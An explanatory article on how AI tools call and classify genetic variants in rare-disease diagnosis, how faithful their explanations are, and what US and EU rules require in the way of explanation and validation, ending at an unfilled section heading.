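# Explaining and checking AI findings in clinical genomics

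## From a DNA sample to a report: where AI acts and what there is to check

Clinical genomics is the branch of medicine that reads a patient's DNA to diagnose disease or guide treatment. Much of its work concerns rare disease. Doctors have described about 7,000 rare diseases, which together affect roughly 1 in 17 people in the United Kingdom, according to the guideline for laboratories in the UK and Ireland, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024). According to the same guideline, one person's genome differs at 5 million places from the reference sequence, the standard human sequence that laboratories use for comparison. Nearly all of these differences, called variants, are harmless, but one of them, or a pair, may be the cause of a child's illness.

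Nobody can go through 5 million variants by hand, so software does most of the sifting. A growing share of that software is artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly machine learning, which means programs that derive their rules from examples. The people who receive the output can ask how the program reached it, and they can also look for evidence from outside the program that the output is right. How far each approach can succeed varies from one step of the process to the next.

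A variant call is the claim that a patient's DNA differs from the reference at a given place. It includes a genotype, which states whether the patient carries no copy, one copy or two copies of the variant. A variant classification is a claim about whether the variant causes disease. A laboratory can call a variant correctly but misclassify it, or carefully classify a variant that the patient does not have.

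In an invented example, a three-year-old girl has seizures, does not speak and walks unsteadily. Her paediatrician suspects a rare genetic disease, and AI may already have played a part. *AI in variant analysis* (Wilk, Taluri and colleagues, 2026) mentions Face2Gene, a program that compares a child's face with the facial features of known syndromes, among the tools that could help doctors decide whom to test. The girl and both her parents give blood samples.

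### From blood to a variant call

The laboratory extracts DNA from the blood, breaks it into fragments and loads them into a sequencing machine. Common machines produce millions of reads, which are short stretches of 100 to 200 bases (the four chemical letters of DNA). Each base has a quality score on the Phred scale, Q = −10 log₁₀ p, where p is the estimated probability that the machine misread the base. The two usual reference points are Q20, an error rate of 1%, and Q30, an error rate of 0.1% (Bonfiglio, Legati and colleagues, 2024, *Best practices for germline variant and DNA methylation analysis*).

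Alignment software then compares each read with the reference to find where the read most probably came from. BWA-MEM, the most widely used program for this, is a conventional algorithm. The aligned reads covering a position form a stack called the pileup, and the number of reads in it is the depth. A whole-genome test for an inherited condition needs a depth of at least 30 to 40, according to *Tutorial for variant interrogation in tumor samples* (Arseneau, MacLean and colleagues, 2026). A scientist can inspect the pileup read by read in a viewer such as the Integrative Genomics Viewer.

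At one position in the girl's data, the reference has a G. Of 34 reads, 18 have G and 16 have A. People carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so a nearly even split suggests that one of her copies has the change. A program called a variant caller infers such changes. Older callers apply statistical formulas to the reads. Wilk and colleagues list several that use machine learning, including Clair3, DNAscope, DeepTrio and Google's DeepVariant, which turns the pileup into a kind of image and uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each genotype.

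A caller can report a variant that isn't there. Random misreadings are an unlikely cause at this depth, since sixteen independent errors, each with a 0.1% chance, will practically never fall on the same position. Errors that many reads share are more dangerous. Laboratories often copy the DNA before sequencing, and a mistake in an early copy can appear in many reads descended from the same molecule, so software marks these duplicates and callers ignore them. Software can also map reads to the wrong place. Bonfiglio and colleagues note that including sequences of uncertain location in the reference prevents much of this wrong mapping and so avoids many false calls. However, adding alternative versions of highly variable regions makes the caller miss real variants there, because reads no longer fit only one place.

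The other error is a missed variant. A test with an average depth of 34 can have a depth of only 8 at a difficult spot. If the girl carries one copy of a variant there, the chance that at most one of the eight reads shows it is 9 in 256, or about 3.5%. At a depth of 30, the same chance is about 3 in 100 million. Arseneau and colleagues warn that a poor choice of minimum depth or quality produces false calls in one direction and missed variants in the other. They write about tumours, but the trade-off also holds for inherited variants. A reviewer can look up a false call because it is listed in a file, but a missed variant leaves no entry to explain, and nobody examines it unless the laboratory checks which regions the test failed to cover.

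### From millions of variants to a shortlist

Filters now discard most of the variants the caller found, and the strongest filter is frequency. A variant that one healthy adult in a hundred carries is very unlikely to cause a severe dominant disease of childhood. Laboratories look up such frequencies in gnomAD, a public database whose fourth version holds data from 807,162 people. This filter needs no AI, but it can discard the variant that causes the disease. Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, caution that population databases contain disease-causing variants and should not be treated as collections of healthy people. The databases also hold little data on some ancestries, so a variant that is common among the girl's relatives may look rare.

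Suppose that 300 variants remain. A variant effect predictor, a model that estimates how likely a variant is to disrupt function or cause disease, scores each one. The girl's variant is a missense variant, which replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. AlphaMissense, a neural network, and REVEL, which combines several older scores, both score such changes. SpliceAI predicts whether a variant disturbs splicing, the step in which the cell cuts and joins the RNA copy of a gene. Evo 2 is a language model trained on DNA sequences instead of text. The error to watch for at this step is a high score for a harmless change or a low score for a harmful one. Even a correct score covers only the change and the protein, and harm to that protein may have nothing to do with the girl's seizures.

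Ranking systems such as AI-MARRVEL, Franklin and Illumina's Emedgene address that gap by combining the variant data with the patient's recorded symptoms and putting the candidates in order. Some newer systems use language models for this. A wrong ranking may be due to the model or equally to the request form. If the paediatrician writes only "developmental delay", hundreds of genes fit, and the right one may be ranked fortieth when the scientist reads only the first twenty. Durkie and colleagues therefore make the clinician responsible for supplying enough clinical detail, and find a shortlist of suspected genes useful where the clinician can offer one.

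### Classifying the variant

The girl's missense variant comes out near the top, and a scientist classifies it using the ACMG/AMP framework. Richards and colleagues set the framework's rules on behalf of the two professional bodies in its name, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) and, listed first, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). It has five categories: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, a threshold they admitted was arbitrary.

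Laboratories record each piece of evidence as a code. The first letter gives the direction, P for pathogenic or B for benign, and the letters after it give the usual strength: very strong (VS), strong (S), moderate (M) or supporting (P). The number at the end distinguishes codes of the same strength. A laboratory may raise or lower the strength if the evidence in a particular case warrants it. In the version that Durkie and colleagues recommend, very strong evidence for pathogenicity carries 8 points, strong 4, moderate 2 and supporting 1, and evidence for a benign effect carries negative points. A variant is classified as pathogenic if its total is 10 or more, likely pathogenic at 6 to 9, uncertain at 0 to 5, likely benign at −1 to −5, and benign at −6 or less. The sum for the girl might look like this.

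| Code | Claim | Strength in this case | Points | What a scientist can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2 | The variant is absent from population databases | Supporting | 1 | The gnomAD entry, and whether gnomAD covers the position well |
| PP3 | An effect predictor gives a damaging score | Moderate | 2 | The score and the laboratory's thresholds for it |
| PS2 | The variant is new in the child, and tests confirm who her parents are | Strong | 4 | The reads of all three family members |

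The points total 7, which makes the variant likely pathogenic. The table also shows how errors at earlier steps affect the classification. If the effect score is wrong and its 2 points are removed, the total drops to 5 and the variant becomes uncertain. If the caller missed the same variant in the mother, the 4 points for a new variant don't apply, and 3 remain. The worst case is a false call in the girl's sample alone. It could receive all 7 points even though the variant doesn't exist, because it would be absent from gnomAD and from both parents, and a predictor would score it like any other change.

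The working group behind the 2015 framework tested two scoring systems at a workshop in 2013, and most participants preferred points. The group rejected points because fixed point values implied a quantitative understanding that the science did not support. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) later showed that the framework's strength levels fit a scale on which points are additive and proportional to the logarithm of the odds. This makes the old rules coherent, but it does not prove that any particular code is weighted correctly.

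The change of method leaves most variants in the same category. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information*, a study of expert panels' guidelines, applied points to 6,606 variants and moved 299 of them (4.5%) to another category. The cut-offs at the benign end are less settled. *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of infertile men, requires −7 for "benign", the UK guideline requires −6, and the slides of a talk by Laner (2026) set the cut-off at −4. A label from an automated tool is therefore hard to interpret unless the tool also states the cut-offs it uses.

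Several commercial products do this scoring automatically. *Discovery of Causative Genetic Variants in Patients with Congenital and/or Developmental Anomalies*, an exome study (one that sequences only the protein-coding part of the genome), used automatic scores from VarSome Clinical or Franklin to help classify variants. Wilk and colleagues observe that some codes are easier to automate than others. Absence from a database is easy to compute, for example, while membership of a "mutational hot spot" (PM1) is loosely defined. The software can misclassify a variant by applying a code too readily or by counting the same evidence twice. Illumina's *New in Emedgene V100.39.0 (October 16th, 2025)* (2025) describes two safeguards: an alert on variants that need custom curation, and an option to leave out PP5 and BP6, the codes that give credit for another source's classification. Durkie and colleagues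 want laboratories to classify variants independently of published classifications, but a laboratory that leaves those two codes switched on relies partly on other sources' classifications.

Human experts do not agree perfectly either. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave experienced laboratories 30 variants together with the supporting evidence, so that differences in access to evidence could not explain differences in the result. When "likely pathogenic" was merged with "pathogenic" and "likely benign" with "benign", 28 of the 30 variants reached more than 90% agreement. For one deletion, though, 16 curators chose likely pathogenic and 10 chose uncertain. Another case is directly relevant to AI because the only evidence for classifying the variant, a missense variant, was a computational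 prediction. It scored −1 and so became likely benign. Every curator who classified it reached that category under the draft rules, but 42% of them disagreed with it. Under the UK guideline the same variant would remain uncertain, because a single evidence code is normally not enough. Even the strongest code for pathogenicity, worth 8 points, needs a second to support it.

The pilot used version 4 of the framework, which keeps the five categories and makes points part of the standard. Version 4 is still a draft. ClinGen, the consortium that develops the detailed rules, warns that the scoring calculator is not for clinical use, and its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes to the calculator as late as July 2026.

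### When the evidence does not suffice

If the girl's parents had not given blood, her variant would have stayed at 3 points and been classed as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS). Doctors should not base treatment on a VUS, a category that covers probabilities of disease from 10% to 90%. In the ACMG statement *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) estimate that about a third of reports from multigene panels contain at least one VUS, with higher rates in ancestry groups that research has neglected. They also find that 75% to 95% of the VUS that laboratories later reclassify move towards benign.

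That figure is an average and can mislead about a single gene. *Reassessment of FBN1 variants of uncertain significance using updated ClinGen guidance* re-examined 72 VUS in the gene behind Marfan syndrome. Gene-specific rules reclassified 29 of them as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and revised criteria for family and symptom evidence reclassified 16 of the other 43. Mighton and colleagues encourage laboratories to make the category more informative by dividing it into VUS-high, VUS-mid and VUS-low. In the *FBN1* study, VUS-high meant 4 or 5 points and VUS-mid meant 2 or 3, so the girl's variant would have been a VUS-mid without her parents' samples. The useful next step would have been to test her parents, because a better explanation of the effect score could not have supplied the missing 4 points.

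### Who reviews what

The clinical scientist working on the case sees the most. She can open the reads, the database entries and the codes, and she decides which of the ranked variants to classify fully. Durkie and colleagues insist on professional judgement at this step and ask laboratories to store the data sources as an audit trail.

The laboratory director who signs the report works mainly from the scientist's draft, with its proposed category and the reasons for it. Richards and colleagues recommend that a board-certified molecular geneticist or molecular genetic pathologist, or someone with equivalent training, interpret the results. Someone with this training can recheck the reads and the evidence codes, but whether they do so for a particular variant depends on finding something doubtful in the draft. A false call with tidy evidence codes gives them no reason for doubt.

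The paediatrician usually sees only the final report. *Genomic testing for RET in the clinic* lists what UK reports usually contain: the gene, the standard name of the variant, the reference transcript and genome version, and the category. Durkie and colleagues recommend adding the evidence codes and their strengths in an appendix. The appendix would show her that a prediction contributed 2 of 7 points, but she still could not see the pileup. Many physicians also report limited training in genetics. Wilk and colleagues point out that the human provider is still legally responsible for acting on a wrong classification.

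Unlike the laboratory, the child's clinician can examine the patient. Durkie and colleagues recommend a case discussion, often just an exchange of e-mails, in which she says whether the child's symptoms fit the variant. This can expose a wrong ranking or an overconfident classification, but it offers little protection against a false variant call in a gene that happens to match the symptoms.

### Explanation, faithfulness and verification

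A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, as when it adds 1, 2 and 4 points. The neural network behind an effect score is not interpretable, because its output depends on a great many internal numbers that individually mean nothing to a reader.

For such a network, developers offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has given its output. Suppose a predictor gives the girl's variant 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. A second program varies the inputs, measures how the score changes, and attributes most of the 0.93 to conservation, meaning that fish, mice and humans all have the same amino acid at this position.

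Faithfulness is the degree to which such an account matches what the model computed. We can test it by removing the conservation data and running the model again. If the score falls from 0.92 to 0.40, the account has some support, but if it stays at 0.92, the account is unfaithful. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that different attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction, so nobody should take faithfulness for granted.

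Plausibility is the degree to which the account looks right to an expert. Conservation is a highly plausible reason because changes at conserved positions often do harm. But plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave conservation as the reason for every variant would satisfy most geneticists most of the time.

An output is verifiable if a reviewer can establish whether it is right or wrong from evidence that does not come from the model. The call in the girl's gene is verifiable, since the laboratory can sequence that stretch again by another method. The effect score is verifiable only if someone can measure what the altered protein does, and for many genes no such test exists. Wilk and colleagues ask for models that are both auditable, with a record of the data sources behind each result, and explainable, with a measure of each feature's influence. The record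 of sources helps a reviewer more, because she can read the database entry or published case for herself, while a measure of influence only tells her about the model.

An explanation can be faithful even when the call it explains is wrong. Suppose another child's pileup also shows 16 reads with an unexpected A, but these reads come from a near-identical copy of the gene elsewhere in the genome, and the alignment software has put them in the wrong place. The caller reports one copy of the variant, and an attribution method identifies the 16 reads as the cause of the call. This explanation is faithful, because the call disappears without those reads, and plausible, because 16 clean reads look like good evidence to a scientist. The child does not have the variant, but to discover that, someone has to notice that the reads fit a second location equally well, notice that the same A appears in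 both parents and in many unrelated people, or retest the DNA with a method that can distinguish the gene from its near-identical copy.

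## What laws and laboratory standards require of an explanation

The girl's laboratory may have to explain its software to a regulator, an accrediting body, her paediatrician and her parents. Each wants a different kind of explanation, but legal texts often use one word, such as "transparency", for all of them.

A regulator mostly wants documentation of what data the developers used, how they tested the program and where it performs badly. This information is the same for every patient. The paediatrician is more likely to want reasons for one output, such as why this variant scored 0.93. A scientist who suspects the score is wrong needs to be able to overrule it in practice, which takes time, authority and usually some evidence besides the score.

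Any of these can exist without the others. A laboratory can have 300 pages of documentation on a variant caller and still not know why it called a particular variant in a particular child. A scientist can sequence the DNA again with another method and use the result to overrule a caller that nobody can explain.

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose disease can be one. Congress narrowed that power in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports clinical decisions is no longer a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

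1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
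4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she decides about an individual patient.

FDA interprets the statute in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version published on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, and a developer may satisfy the statute in another way. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) thought it unusual that FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

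In January, FDA moved its exclusion of software for urgent decisions from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4. The National Law Review noticed that the 6 January version of the guidance still had the old wording in at least one place, and FDA replaced that version on 29 January to remove it. The move makes some sense because FDA now excludes urgent decisions on the grounds that a professional in a hurry has no time for review.

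Criterion 3 allows a program to list or rank options, but not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. A program that names only one option fails this criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) describes this policy as new. FDA gives the example of a program that predicts the risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program also uses genetic variants whose relevance to the prediction nobody has established, FDA will continue to treat it as a device.

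### Sequencing data as a "pattern"

Criterion 1 decides most genomics cases. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and it names sequencing as an example. A sequencing machine records fluorescent light from tagged DNA, and software converts the light into bases. FDA counts the resulting sequences as patterns. It also counts variant call format (VCF) files, the standard files for listing the variants that software finds in a sequence, even if they have been filtered to include only variants associated with disease.

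Software fails Criterion 1 if it analyses such data, in FDA's words, "to identify genetic variants or mutations or their clinical implications or relevance". This wording covers both claims in a genetic report, the variant call and the variant classification.

None of this is new in substance. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) observed that the definitions in the previous guidance already excluded virtually all decision support that analyses DNA sequencing data. The 2026 text adds a contrast between patterns and single measurements. A blood pressure reading at one visit is generally not a pattern, while a continuous stream of glucose readings is. Genetic data fall between the two. A sequencer measures each position many times, so "pattern" describes the raw reads well enough, but it suits a filtered list of twelve variants less well because that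 list is a result a scientist could read aloud to a colleague.

Criterion 1 does not depend on the quality of an explanation. A variant caller would be a device even if it displayed every read and gave perfect reasons for every genotype.

### What a clinician must receive

Criterion 4 is the closest American device law comes to requiring an explanation, but it is strictly a condition for an exemption. A developer who does not want to meet it can sell the software as a device and follow the FDA rules for devices. Bass, Berry & Sims describe companies making this choice. Some show clinicians the data, sources and logic behind a recommendation and claim the exemption, while others with similar products withhold that information, often because it is proprietary.

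FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional the following:

- the purpose of the program, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method (FDA's examples include expert panels, statistical modelling and AI), the data, and the results of clinical studies;
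- for each patient, the relevant information and what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted value.

Most of these items document the system. Only the last concerns the individual patient, though FDA adds that it helps a professional to see how the program applied its logic to a particular case, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. The recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary.

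One of FDA's examples shows how much detail it expects. A program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. But the program fails Criterion 4 because the clinician isn't told which items in the patient's record it considered, which variables most influenced the recommendation, whether the developers kept development and validation data separate, or how the cases were spread across sites and ethnic groups.

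The other program ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It discloses its inputs but still fails because the user cannot open the full study reports or see which studies best match the patient.

The depression example sets the more useful standard, because a clinician who can open the studies can find out if the ranking is wrong. A list of influential variables is less helpful, because a post-hoc attribution method could produce one for almost any model, and FDA sets no test of whether the list reflects how the model reached its result. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, advises developers that the more a program is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that FDA will call it a device. A developer could reduce that risk with a plausible explanation, even if it is not faithful to the model.

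FDA justifies Criterion 4 by automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. In genomics, the second error would include never looking for a variant that the variant-calling software missed. FDA holds that the bias grows when time is short, so no amount of documentation will exempt software for urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), FDA has left open when a decision counts as time-critical. A rapid genome test for a newborn in intensive care might well qualify, but this is uncertain.

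### A caller, an effect score and a literature summary

The variant caller is the easiest of the programs in the girl's case to classify. It takes in reads and puts out variants, a function FDA describes under Criterion 1. That makes it a device if someone sells it for clinical use, regardless of the other criteria.

It is harder to decide whether software that gives an effect score is exempt. A predictor that runs over the girl's VCF file and scores 300 variants is not, because it analyses a pattern for its clinical relevance. The case is less clear if a scientist types in a single missense variant from a finished report, because FDA accepts some genetic results as ordinary medical information. In one of FDA's exempt examples, software uses a patient's *BRCA1* status from her record, along with family history and earlier mammograms, to suggest more frequent screening. In another, a clinician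 enters the mutation found by an FDA-authorised test of the gene *EGFR* in lung cancer, and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test.

Both of those results have an accepted meaning, but the girl's variant does not yet have one, which is why the scientist wants a score. FDA says that "well-understood and accepted sources" must support the relevance of medical information to patient care, and a new missense variant would have difficulty meeting that condition. The guidance gives no example of a predictor used in this way. The safer reading is that the score remains a device function, because it assesses the clinical meaning of a genetic sequence.

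The *EGFR* example has a counterpart among the devices, a program that reads a VCF file and recommends FDA-approved treatments based on what it finds. Two programs could thus start from the same mutation and recommend the same drug, but only one would be exempt. For the exempt program, a clinician enters a specific result from an authorised test, while the other program reads the sequencing output directly.

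A literature summary has the best chance of exemption. FDA lists software that matches a patient's medical information to peer-reviewed publications as an exempt type, provided it also meets Criterion 4. A program that takes the girl's symptoms and her reported variant and returns relevant papers could qualify if it identified the papers, made the full reports available, showed which ones fit her best and listed any missing information. It would lose the exemption if it picked variants out of her VCF file on its own. It might also lose it if it concluded that this variant causes her seizures, because Criterion 3 rules out a specific diagnostic output, although FDA makes a concession when only one answer is appropriate.

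The exemption is therefore open to the program whose output a reviewer can check most easily, by reading the papers. She cannot fully check the variant caller or the effect score, though how much she can check differs between them. FDA can review the performance of those two programs instead.

### Tests that a laboratory develops for itself

That option is of limited importance because much of clinical genomics does not reach FDA as a product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025) defines a laboratory-developed test (LDT) as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, and says that such tests increasingly include AI software. A genome test for a child with seizures would typically be an LDT.

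FDA long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) but mostly chose not to use it. On 6 May 2024 it published a rule that added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products. The rule would have required most LDTs to meet device requirements, in stages over four years.

The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas vacated the rule. The court read "device" to mean a product of commerce, not a service (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and found that Congress had never implicitly granted FDA the power it claimed. FDA removed the ten words in September 2025 (*Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025).

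In the same notice, FDA estimates that without the rule, laboratories and others save about $1.4 billion a year, while patients and others lose benefits worth about $3.7 billion a year (over 20 years, with future amounts discounted at 7%). The savings could be from $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion a year and the lost benefits from $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion, so FDA concedes that the rule might have done more harm than good. FDA's estimates do not include any effect on innovation.

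The judgment protects the laboratory's service, but it is less clear whether it protects every piece of software used in that service. Hogan Lovells' *LDTs, IVDs, RUOs, reagents, collection kits, and analytical software* warns that a program that interprets clinical data or estimates a patient's risk can be a device even if the test around it is exempt. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) takes the same view, and adds that enforcement has remained limited, perhaps because FDA is wary of another lawsuit. Both law firms advise companies in this market, and issuing such warnings is part of their business. Still, the distinction makes sense for bought software. A company that sells a variant caller to fifty laboratories is selling a product, while a laboratory that writes its own caller and uses it only in its own test is much closer to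 what the court described.

On 19 May 2026, Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill under which laboratory-developed tests (LDTs) would no longer count as devices and would instead come under an expanded version of the existing laboratory law. The law firm Arnold & Porter sees the bill more as a transfer of authority than as deregulation, because it keeps requirements on test validity and transparency and in some respects extends them.

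### What laboratory law and the profession ask instead

The existing law is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administer. Its regulations took effect in 1992, and the National Law Review describes them as substantially unchanged. They mainly require laboratories to validate their tests. Before a laboratory reports results from a test that FDA has not cleared or approved, it must establish the test's accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity and specificity (how well the test detects its target and avoids false detections), and range of reportable results. A qualified director is responsible for the laboratory's work.

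These duties fit variant calling well, because a laboratory can run its caller on reference samples with known variants and count the errors. But they fit variant classification poorly, because CLIA covers whether a test measures correctly, not whether the measurement predicts disease. Other bodies cover part of that gap. Arnold & Porter point to New York State, which reviews certain LDTs for clinical as well as analytical validity before laboratories may use them, and to MolDx, a programme that examines clinical validity when deciding whether to pay for a test.

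CLIA does not require a laboratory to explain why its software produced a particular output. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention have begun to ask whether the rules need to change for AI. On 16 July 2026 they published a request for information, a set of questions that creates no duties. One of its topics is AI that helps interpret results, with next-generation sequencing among the examples, according to *Tying Together* (2026), an article on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy. The agencies ask how laboratories verify the performance of such systems.

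They also ask about "data-only facilities", organisations that interpret genetic data or calculate risk scores without receiving a sample. If the girl's hospital sequences her DNA and sends the file to a company that ranks the variants, the company might count as a software supplier or as a laboratory that needs its own certificate. Discoveries in Health Policy notes that this classification would determine who is legally responsible for the interpretation. The ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, was preparing a response before comments closed on 14 September.

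Professional bodies go further than CLIA, but they too focus mostly on performance. The College of American Pathologists (CAP) inspects and accredits laboratories against detailed checklists. In *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, a concept paper for the CAP, Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024) wrote that there were still no formal guidelines on how a pathology laboratory should validate a machine learning system. The CAP's next big checklist revision dealt mainly with other matters. In an interview, *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation* (College of American Pathologists, 2025), Earle Collum describes new requirements for laboratories that work with scanned slides, which must validate or verify images and data they send elsewhere and monitor scanning failures. The edition also has a new disclaimer about AI, but it only tells users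 not to run the text of the checklists through AI tools, because the CAP owns the text.

The ACMG provides a framework for classifying variants, with specialist review. Its 2015 standards advise against using computational predictions as the sole evidence for a clinical claim. Under its technical standards for sequencing, a laboratory should also decide when to confirm a call by a second method. These measures limit the harm a predictor can do by itself and give a named person the authority to disagree with its predictions, but they don't show the reviewer how it works.

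### The European Union

Under European law, as under American law, the first question is whether the software is a device. Under the in vitro diagnostics regulation of 2017 (IVDR), software that a company intends for diagnosis from a patient's sample can itself be a device. Human genetic testing falls in class C, the second highest of four risk classes, so a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the product before the company may sell it. Hospitals and similar institutions can make a tool for their own use without that assessment if they meet certain conditions, which include having a quality management system and not passing the tool to another organisation.

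The IVDR also imposes a duty to explain that applies whether or not a test uses AI. Article 4 requires member states to ensure that people who have a genetic test for medical purposes receive relevant information about its nature, significance and implications. From this information, the girl's parents can learn what a likely pathogenic variant means for her and for any future children, without an explanation of neural networks.

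The AI Act of 2024 adds rules for "high-risk" AI. One way a product can qualify as high-risk is if it comes under a listed EU law, such as the IVDR, and needs assessment by an outside body, called a notified body. A commercial variant caller or effect predictor in class C meets both conditions. On a plain reading, a hospital's own tool does not meet the second, because no notified body has to assess it.

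Article 13 of the act sets out what a provider must give the organisation that uses the system. The system must be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must state its purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that can lead to risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of the words "where applicable", Article 13 probably does not require every system to produce reasons for each output, but a provider must describe such explanations if the system offers them.

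Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse it. For the girl's variant, this would mean that the scientist can remove a call from the draft report or refuse to count a score as evidence. Software that lets the scientist do this meets very little of the requirement if she has only four minutes per case and no second test to consult.

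These duties had not begun to apply to diagnostics by October 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to move medical devices and diagnostics to another part of the act, where Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

Article 86 of the act gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used the AI for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, which sets out sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Diagnostic software that is high-risk only because it is a regulated product is not on that list, so the girl's parents could not use Article 86 to ask why a predictor scored her variant as it did.

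People seeking an explanation might rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained this right in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims trade secrets, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests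 against the customer's.

"Actually applied" is stronger than any wording in FDA's guidance. It comes close to requiring that an explanation be faithful, not just plausible.

The parents may struggle to use the right to an explanation because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a well-run laboratory, a scientist classifies the variant and a director signs the report. The Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can count as the automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A laboratory that passed on every automatic classification unread might fall under that ruling, but one whose staff really review the classifications probably would not. Better human review therefore weakens the patient's claim to an explanation of the software.

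| Rules | Documentation of the system | Reasons for one output | Ability to overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's Criterion 4, as a condition for exemption | Inputs, method, data and validation results | Relevant patient information, including what is missing | The professional must not have to rely primarily on the software |
| CLIA | Evidence of the test's performance | No specific duty for software | A director is responsible for the laboratory's work |
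| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions with accuracy, limits and known risks | Information that helps to explain the output, where applicable | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output |
| GDPR, for solely automated decisions | No general duty to publish the algorithm | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | A right to human intervention and to contest the decision |

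### Requiring explanations or requiring validation

Explanations are useful because average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular result is correct. Suppose a caller reports 5 million variants in a genome and is right about 99.9% of them. That leaves 5,000 false calls, and the validation study can't show whether the girl's variant is one of them. The reasons for a single output might help show whether it is wrong. If a program ranks a treatment highly because of a trial in adults, a paediatrician can see that the reason does not apply to a child of three. FDA relies on this kind of judgement when it exempts software whose basis a professional can review, and Hogan Lovells expect regulators to emphasise explainability more in future.

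Opponents say that such demands go beyond the law and slow down useful tools. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH 2020) told FDA that an earlier draft of its guidance strayed from the language of the statute, and that over-regulation could deprive patients of the benefits of decision support. Laboratories similarly argue that they need to be able to adapt LDTs quickly as the science changes. They usually propose validation under CLIA instead, which measures how often the laboratory is right. A laboratory can measure this for a variant call whether or not anyone understands how the variant caller works.

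Validation is the better safeguard for variant calls, because reference samples and second methods can check them independently. It offers less for classifications, because the correct classification of many variants is unknown and errors can't be counted. Explanations of classifications are also the most tempting and the hardest to check. FDA's own examples suggest that the choice between validation and explanation is partly a false one. Two of the faults in the mammography program concerned what the clinician could learn about its inputs and influential variables, and another concerned missing details of its validation. A clinician who knows that the developers tested a predictor on few patients of her patient's ancestry has good reason to distrust its score, and she can act on that without knowing how the network computed it.

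How often clinicians use such information has to be measured. The Cures Act requires FDA to report every two years on the risks and benefits of the software Congress exempted, and in July 2026 the agency asked the public for input on its next report. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the topics include transparency of outputs, oversight of recommendations and monitoring of over-reliance.

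## How a deep-learning variant caller reaches a call

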